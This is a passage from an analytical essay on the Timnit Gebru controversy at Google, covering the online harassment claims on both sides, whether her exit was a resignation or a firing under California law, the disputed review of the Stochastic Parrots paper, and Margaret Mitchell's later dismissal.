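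Domingos did treat one of them that way. "Bili Franklin" posted screenshots from Blind, a forum where workers write anonymously after proving that they have a company email address. The screenshots showed an anonymous user accusing Gebru of "rancid egomaniacal outbursts". Schiffer dates that post to 31 December. Domingos's tweet sharing it is dated 24 January and says that "this is what people inside Google think" of her. The Blind user probably worked at Google, but the screenshots showed only one person's opinion, and more than 2,600 Google employees had signed the open letter supporting Gebru.

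Bender reported the account to Twitter for harassment and called it a sock puppet, an account run under a false identity. On 26 January Domingos accused her of dismissing a "Latinx LGBTQ" employee "just because she dares to criticize" Gebru. Kelly Ellis, a former Google engineer, replied the next day that Google had no employee by that name and that the account kept changing its photograph. Google's later statement supports Bender and Ellis.

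Some people accused Domingos of running a sock puppet himself. He denied it, and they produced no proof. Nothing published shows who ran any of these profiles.

The racist messages came from anonymous Twitter and email accounts. Some called Gebru a bitch and told her to "go back to Africa", while others said Google had hired her only because she was Black. Schiffer quotes the messages but does not say who sent them, how many there were, or whether the senders also ran the accounts that posed as Google employees.

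### The critics' complaints

In his replies to Goforth, Domingos complained that Gebru and others had defamed, attacked and harassed him, and warned that he would defend his good name "by all means necessary". He did not identify a false statement in the remarks that Goforth quotes. The sock-puppet accusation is the most likely to be defamatory, because it is a claim of fact that would harm a scientist's reputation. His accusers owed him evidence for it, just as he owed Gebru evidence that she had made Google toxic. The insults he attributes to Anandkumar, such as "shameful bigot", were harsh, but they are judgements of him and so harder to prove false.

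In his Quillette essay, Domingos writes that someone threatened him with a complaint under Title IX, the US law against sex discrimination in education. He says he simply thanked them for illustrating how people misuse the law to crush free speech. He does not name the person, quote the threat or mention any proceedings. If it happened as he describes, the threat was serious even for a retired professor, because a formal complaint can bring an investigation, whatever its merits.

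He also writes that "the mob went after my university". The computer science school publicly criticized him, and Ed Lazowska told GeekWire that its leaders wanted to "distance the school from his views". Neither fact shows who contacted the school or what they asked for.

The people on Anandkumar's list have a better-documented grievance, since she posted the list publicly. Domingos says many of them were junior researchers and that they were "aghast". He was not neutral, but Schiffer, who is much more sympathetic to his opponents, also reports that people on the list protested. A junior researcher had good reason to worry when a well-known professor and industry research director treated a "like" on Twitter as something to answer for. Neither writer names anyone who lost work or received threats because of the list.

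Anandkumar cited her own safety when she left Twitter but, in the words GeekWire quotes, did not describe a particular threat. Joe Redmon, a computer-vision researcher, told Domingos on 1 February that "you and your buddies threatened her employment and bullied her off Twitter". Domingos's announcement that he was contacting her employer partly supports the charge about her job.

### Comparing the complaints

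| Act alleged | Who alleged it | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domingos insulted Gebru and her defenders and kept returning to her threads | Gebru and supporters; Katherine Heller of NeurIPS objected to his tweets | Public posts | His former school criticised his language but announced no penalty |
| Gebru and others defamed and harassed Domingos | Domingos | Public post for Gebru's insult; assertion for the rest | He threatened to defend his name; Goforth and Schiffer report no lawsuit |
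| Lissack flooded Gebru and her colleagues with replies | Gebru and supporters | Public posts | Twitter suspended him for eight days; he later deleted the account |
| Lissack sent unwanted messages to colleagues, supporters and a relative | Recipients | Named witnesses: Dean had seen reports, and Lissack explained some messages to Schiffer | Dean asked him to stop |
| Anandkumar published the names of people linked to Domingos's posts | People on the list; Domingos | Public post, since deleted | She removed the list and apologised in general terms |
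| Domingos and others put pressure on Anandkumar's employer | Redmon | Public statements by Domingos | She left Twitter for a time; the employer's part is unknown |
| Opponents put pressure on Domingos's university | Domingos | Assertion, though the school did respond publicly | No formal consequences, by his account |
| Someone threatened Domingos with a sex-discrimination complaint | Domingos | Assertion | He mentions no proceedings |
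| Anonymous accounts posed as Google employees to attack Gebru | Gebru; Bender; Ellis | Public posts; a Google spokesperson | Nobody has identified who ran them |
| Strangers sent Gebru racist messages | Gebru | Messages quoted by Schiffer | Nobody has identified the senders |

People on both sides called nearly all of this harassment, although the acts differed a good deal in seriousness. "Deranged activists" and "go fuck yourself" are harsh, but each was a single remark in an argument both people had joined. Domingos had less excuse for returning to Gebru's threads for weeks, though she could block him and he was criticising a public figure over a public event.

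Few of Lissack's tweets would have done much harm alone, but he sent so many that the people he tagged had to read them, block him or leave the conversation. Publishing names, as Anandkumar did, exposes people who may have done no more than click a button, and whoever publishes the list cannot control what readers do with it.

Contacting an employer can be legitimate when the complaint concerns conduct at work. Lissack's report to Bender's university might have qualified, but in his published critique he called the paper one-sided and did not allege invented data or copying. Contacting a relative is much harder to defend, because the relative had no part in the argument and the message showed the person he was angry with that he could reach their family.

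Racist abuse is the clearest case of harassment because it attacks a person's ancestry and contains no argument to answer. None of the critics quoted by Schiffer, Goforth or GeekWire describes receiving anything comparable. The two sides' experiences were therefore unequal, though this does not make the critics' complaints false.

### Do civil critics "enable the trolls"?

Gebru argued that more respectable people shared the blame for the abuse. She told Schiffer that Dean "enables these people" and keeps his distance because he is not the one telling her to go back to Africa. She thought Domingos was also too smart to say such things, and said, "They hide behind civility and enable the trolls."

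She reasons that when a prominent critic targets someone in front of a large audience, some of that audience sends the target abuse. In her view, the critic benefits when the target tires or loses her temper, and can truthfully say that he wrote none of the abuse.

The natural reply is that critics are not responsible for what strangers do. If they were, no one could criticize a person with abusive enemies without being blamed for the abuse, and anyone could discredit an opponent by sending abuse in the opponent's name. It would also be unfair to blame Gebru for whatever strangers wrote to Dean after she named him in the tweet that became a national story. But it is hard for Domingos to make this reply consistently, because his essay treats Anandkumar as the "ringleader" of a mob and holds her responsible for its campaign.

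Gebru's argument lacks evidence as an explanation of the racist messages. No published evidence connects the people who sent them to Domingos, Lissack or Dean. Her dismissal was national news a week before Domingos first tweeted about it, so people who wanted to abuse her could have found her without him.

Domingos is answerable for his own conduct, though not for that of racist strangers. He passed on an unverified account's attack and accused Bender of prejudice for doubting that account. The Daily Dot put questions to him for an article that reported the complaints of stalking, and six days after it appeared he welcomed Lissack back to Twitter. These actions lent his reputation to two of the parties Gebru complained about, and he could have criticised her paper just as severely without them. In June, Yann LeCun, who had also quarrelled with Gebru, publicly asked people to stop attacking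 her. Schiffer and Goforth report no similar request from Domingos.

Gebru bases her case against Dean on his silence. Schiffer writes that he said nothing for months, although people had tagged him in many posts. Being tagged does not prove that he read the posts, and an executive cannot answer every hostile tweet about a former employee. But Lissack was also writing to researchers who still worked in Dean's organisation, and as a manager Dean had reason to protect them, whether or not he bore any blame for what strangers sent to Gebru.

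## Was the dispute about research ethics or workplace conduct?

The dispute was about both, at different stages. Megan Kacholia's order to withdraw the Stochastic Parrots paper started an argument about research and who at Google could veto it. When she ended Gebru's employment two weeks later, she instead cited an email Gebru had sent to colleagues. Gebru's supporters usually stress the order, while Google's defenders stress the email. Gebru and many of her supporters also believed that the company was punishing her for complaining about discrimination.

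### The four emails

| Date (2020) | Sender and recipients | Subject | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 December | Gebru to Kacholia | Her conditions for taking her name off the paper and staying at Google | Summaries |
| 1 December | Gebru to the Brain Women and Allies list | Google's diversity work and its handling of the paper | Full text |
| 2 December | Kacholia to Gebru | Refusal of the conditions and the immediate end of her job | Quoted passages |
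| 3 December | Jeff Dean to staff | Google's account of the paper and of her exit | Full text |

The first email is the most important evidence on whether Gebru resigned, but neither side had released it when Data Center Dynamics covered the story. Dean and Gebru summarized it similarly. Dean wrote that if Google did not meet Gebru's demands, "she would leave Google and work on an end date". Gebru tweeted that she had asked to negotiate "a last date" once she was back from vacation, according to MIT Technology Review (2020). Margaret Mitchell, who had received a copy, objected that Gebru "didn't even mention resignation", as The Next Web (2020) reported. Gebru may not have used that word, but she said herself that she had offered to leave.

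In the email to the women's list, which Platformer published, Gebru complained that her part of Google had hired only about 14% women that year and that its leaders had no incentive to do better. She told colleagues to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". She suggested that they instead hold leaders accountable and consider what pressure could come from outside the company. She called the order to retract her paper a way of "silencing marginalized voices". She did not mention her conditions or the possibility of leaving.

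Dean told staff that Gebru had urged them "to stop work on critical DEI programs", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. This exaggerated her message, since she was mostly telling people to change tactics. But his reading had some basis, because she had also written that the company's diversity targets and calls for more mentoring "don't matter".

Kacholia refused the conditions and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects", because parts of Gebru's message to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". She noted that Gebru had sent it to "non-management employees", according to Rappler. In his message to staff, Dean mentioned the list email with regret but did not say that Google had brought Gebru's exit forward because of it. Anyone who read only his message would have thought that she had chosen to leave and that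 Google had simply agreed.

### "Resigned" or "fired"?

Google treated Gebru's offer as a resignation that took effect once Kacholia refused the conditions, while Gebru saw it as the start of a negotiation. Her team mocked the company's version with the word "resignated". Sundar Pichai wrote that she had "left Google unhappily", without calling it a resignation or a firing. In a later interview with the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, Gebru said she was "unequivocally fired in the middle of my vacation".

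Vice reported that California law was on Gebru's side, because it treats workers as fired if they announce a leaving date and the employer then ends the job immediately. The rule is narrower than that and appears in California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, the state's guide to deciding claims for unemployment benefits. Officials ask which side was the "moving party" in ending the job. In one case, a woman gave notice for 15 November, but her employer let her work and paid her only until 31 October. The appeals board called that a discharge. In another, the employer sent a woman home early but paid her until the date she had chosen, and the board said she had quit.

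Gebru had not named a date for leaving, so it is unclear how long Google would have had to keep paying her for her departure to count as quitting. Neither Simonite nor Vice reports whether Google paid her anything beyond 2 December.

Two other cases in the guide partly support Google's position. In one, a woman resigned effective whenever her employer found a replacement, and the board ruled that she had quit even though the employer controlled the timing. But that woman had already decided to leave, whereas Gebru would have stayed if Google had met her conditions. The board has also found that when each side reasonably believes the other ended the job, there is neither a quit nor a discharge. That finding is hard to apply here, because Kacholia's phrase "faster than your email reflects" shows she understood that Gebru had proposed to leave later.

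Employment lawyer James J. McDonald Jr., who wrote a guide for California employers, discusses the general problem in SHRM's *HR Topic*. He writes that unless a contract or company policy requires notice, an employer may end the job as soon as an employee gives notice and need not pay for the notice period, but the state will then probably treat the departure as a termination. Ellen Savage of the California Chamber of Commerce agrees in CalChamber Alert's *Terminating Employee Who Has Given Two Weeks’ Notice* (2015). She adds that the state's decision settles only eligibility for benefits, not whether the employee quit for the purposes of a wrongful termination lawsuit.

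"Fired" describes what happened on 2 December better than "resigned", since Google chose the date and gave a disciplinary reason for it. But "fired" alone leaves out that Gebru had already raised the possibility of leaving. Whether Google treated her fairly depends more on why it acted than on which word is used.

### Did Google suppress the paper?

The open letter called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". The best evidence for this is the way Google objected to the paper. Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a document listing objections to the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document suggested no specific edits. It criticized the paper for being too bleak and treating some topics "casually", and included an assurance that wherever Google itself used such models, its engineers had designed around these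 problems. That last claim defends Google's products, which is not usually a reviewer's job.

Google also had money at stake. Its search engine already used its language model BERT, which the paper mentioned more than a dozen times. One employee who knew the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". After Gebru left, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained internally that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in a different paper on large language models and removed its references to Google's technology. His complaint is useful evidence because it does not depend on anyone's opinion of Gebru.

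Meredith Whittaker, who ran the AI Now Institute at New York University, was more confident than the evidence justifies when she told Vice there was "no question" that Google had used research censorship to retaliate. Dean had encouraged Gebru to think about the models' possible drawbacks, and when she told him about the draft, he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Google would also have let the paper appear without its employees' names, so it was restricting its own researchers rather than blocking publication altogether.

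A desire to suppress the paper explains Google's order to withdraw it much better than it explains Gebru's dismissal. Gebru had offered to take her name off the paper, and that December Google did not dismiss Mitchell or the other three employees who had worked on it. Some people suspected a turf war instead. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models. Two other teams working on responsible AI attended, but nobody had invited Gebru's team.

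### The two-week rule

Dean also gave staff a procedural reason. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper for review only a day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks. Vice's dates fit his claim about when the paper was shared. Gebru submitted it for internal review on 7 October, and it was approved a day later.

Her team replied that Google applied the policy "unevenly and discriminatorily" and had approved "numerous papers" that did not meet the two-week requirement. The Verge's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai apologizes for Timnit Gebru controversy* (2020) describes an internal analysis in which most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it.

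The figures make it hard to believe that Google normally enforced the rule. They cover when papers were approved, whereas Dean complained about when the authors had submitted this one for review, and reviewers can receive a paper on time and still approve it late. But the rule exists so that reviewers can finish before the deadline, and 41% is a large share to approve after it. Neither article breaks down approval times by author or topic, which one would need to tell whether Google also enforced the rule in a discriminatory way.

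The rule is also a weak reason for demanding a retraction in late November. Someone at Google had approved the paper, so the company was partly at fault. Gebru had told public relations and policy staff about the project in September, and the authors could make changes until the end of January 2021, according to The Verge (2020). That left about ten weeks to fix anything a longer review might have caught.

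### Was the paper "advocacy disguised as research"?

Dean's other objection was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research". He said it discussed the environmental impact of large models but left out newer work showing that they could be much more efficient, and that it raised bias without covering recent attempts to reduce it. Colleagues joked that his tombstone would read "I have an objection to Parrots section three" because he repeated the point about energy so often.

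Michael Lissack made a broader charge, calling the paper "advocacy disguised as research". He said it did not disclose that it was a position paper, state its assumptions, or weigh costs against benefits. He listed 12 unstated assumptions that he thought it relied on. One was that an action is fair only if it also benefits the most marginalised people, an idea he took from the philosopher John Rawls. Another was that nothing can offset environmental costs. He argued that readers who share all 12 will find the paper logical, but everyone else needs to see the trade-offs.

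He also thought the authors were right to question the field's obsession with rankings, and he agreed that people might mistake fluent text for coherent thought.

His point about trade-offs is good. The paper's title asks whether language models can be "too big", and nobody can answer that without considering what the larger models are good for. As he noted, a table of energy use means little unless readers know how often someone uses that much energy and what they get in return.

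The accusation of disguise is much weaker. Lissack wrote that such advocacy "borders on fraud" and compared it with the work of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who invented his data. Gebru and her co-authors invented nothing, and they cited the studies they relied on, so readers could check them. Several of the 12 assumptions, such as the idea that methods nobody can explain are worse "under ALL circumstances", are more extreme than the positions most critics of large models hold. Lissack gave line numbers for the assumptions but seldom quoted the text.

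Gebru told MIT Technology Review that the paper had 128 citations and that the authors had sought comments from people who build large language models and from likely critics. They still had a document full of comments to work through. Julien Cornebise, a former researcher at Google's sister company DeepMind, defended the paper as solid and well researched in Bio-IT World's *Google Wades Into Controversy with Dismissal of AI Ethicist Timnit Gebru* (2020). The conference's reviewers accepted it, which shows that it met its field's standards, but not that all its arguments were right. Even if Dean was right about the missing studies, the usual remedy is to add them.

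None of this settles whether Google was right to end Gebru's job. Companies do not normally dismiss researchers for one weak paper, and Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues. A researcher can also write an excellent paper and still behave badly enough as a manager to lose her job. Kacholia cited the email to the list as the reason for the early exit, so that email is more relevant here than the paper's bibliography.

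### Gebru's conduct as a manager

Google's defenders, including Domingos, argued that Gebru had given her employer an ultimatum and could not complain when it said no. Lissack thought she had not acted like an employee "who intended to keep their job". Many employers would also object to a manager who told junior staff that the company's diversity work was pointless and encouraged them to seek outside pressure.

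A Google researcher who spoke to Simonite anonymously said that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm". In the summer of 2020 a colleague had praised a new text generator on an internal mailing list. Gebru warned in reply that such systems could produce racist and sexist language. When others carried on without mentioning her comment, she accused them of ignoring her, and a heated argument about racism and sexism followed. The researcher said such episodes made some people avoid her or certain technical topics. Gebru agreed the argument had become heated but said it had proved productive.

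The order of events is a problem for this explanation. Kacholia demanded the retraction and withheld the written criticism before Gebru sent either email. Google later said that managers had withheld it partly because they feared Gebru would spread it around the company. Her reputation had therefore already affected how they handled a research paper, and their secrecy provoked the emails that Google objected to.

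Her conduct does not explain the speed of the dismissal either. Google could have refused the conditions, warned her about the list email and agreed a leaving date. Instead it bypassed Bengio and cut off her account while she was travelling. Even some people who believed she had behaved badly for a corporate researcher thought the response was clumsy.

### Retaliation for complaints about discrimination

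The email to the list was also a complaint about how Google treated women and Black employees, so it is evidence for two opposing accounts. Kacholia objected to "aspects" of it but did not say which in the passages that Gebru and others quoted. If she meant the advice to stop writing documents, she was criticising how a manager had spoken to staff. If she meant the accusation that Google silenced and dehumanised people like Gebru, she was punishing a complaint of discrimination.

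King & Siegel, a law firm that represents employees, explains in *Dr. Timnit Gebru’s Firing is a Flash Point* that California law protects workers who complain about conduct they reasonably believe to be illegal, and people who speak up for colleagues in protected groups. The firm applied this to complaints about Google's AI products. The law seems to fit Gebru's email about hiring and mistreatment better, although a court would still have to decide whether she lost her job because of that complaint.

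Gebru had been making such complaints for two years. Soon after joining Google, she wrote to the same list about "toxic men" and the lack of women in senior jobs, and had to discuss it with Dean and a human resources representative. In 2019 she, Mitchell and two others circulated a document that said the research teams treated women as "punching bags". She and a colleague also warned Dean that a male researcher had previously been accused of sexual harassment. After Google dismissed him, his lawyers accused the two women of defamation, and Google's lawyers advised them to hire their own lawyers.

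Ifeoma Ozoma, a friend of Gebru's and former Google employee, told NPR that Google had fired her "because of who she is and not because of what she did". Ozoma saw a pattern in how the company treated activists. On the day Gebru lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labour law, accused Google of illegally firing two employees involved in labour organising. The accusation concerned union activity, not race or sex. NPR called it a finding, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) more accurately describes it as a formal complaint.

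Retaliation fits less well with Google's earlier treatment of Gebru. Google promoted her after she complained that a less experienced man had joined at a higher level, and Dean gave her a very positive annual review in October 2020. Gebru responded that Bengio had shielded her. That is plausible, especially since Kacholia bypassed him in December, but it is hard to test.

A comparison with a white or male manager who had sent similar emails would help, but none of these accounts includes one. Julia Carrie Wong, a Guardian reporter, pointed out that Google had given Andy Rubin, an executive facing credible allegations of sexual misconduct, $90 million and a hero's farewell. The contrast is embarrassing for Google, but Rubin was far more senior and his circumstances were very different.

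In his memo to staff, Pichai promised to consider "de-escalation strategies", which implied that tempers had been the problem. Gebru saw a racial stereotype in this and answered, "Don't paint me as an 'angry Black woman'".

### Margaret Mitchell's dismissal

The argument over whether Google was punishing misconduct or retaliating resumed when it fired Mitchell in February 2021. Google cited breaches of its security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential, business-sensitive documents", while her lawyers said it had fired her after she raised "concerns of race and gender equity". When Google suspended her before the firing, the new Alphabet Workers Union, to which she belonged, had said it was "concerned" about retaliation for her activism and her support for Gebru, Fortune reported.

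Both sides were describing the same act, her use of a script to collect her notes on alleged discrimination. She did it because she believed racism and sexism had contributed to Gebru's exit. An employee preparing a discrimination complaint has an obvious reason to save such notes, though a company would understandably want to stop staff from copying confidential files. Much depends on what else she copied. Google's statement mentions business documents, but Simonite's sources described only her notes.

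Google's case against Mitchell was stronger than its case against Gebru in one respect, because Google named a security rule and investigated for about a month. It had ended Gebru's job a day after her email, for breaking unspecified "expectations". Research censorship explains less of Mitchell's case than of Gebru's. Mitchell had worked on the paper and had tried to save it by telling executives that publishing it would show Google could police itself, but Google's stated reasons for acting against her did not involve the paper.

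Critics closely linked the two dismissals. In March 2021, as the paper appeared at its conference, VentureBeat reported on a letter in which Google worker-activists accused the company's leaders of "harassing and intimidating" both women and other members of their team. The activists also urged Congress to strengthen protection for whistleblowers.

Two of those team members, Hanna and Baker, resigned in February 2022 to join Gebru's institute. In their resignation letters, they accused Google of maintaining white supremacy and inequality in its workforce (Hanna and Baker, 2022, *An Ethical Google, and Other Fairy Tales*). Alex Hanna had worked under Gebru and so knew the team well, but the accusations concern the company's culture more than Kacholia's decision on 2 December.
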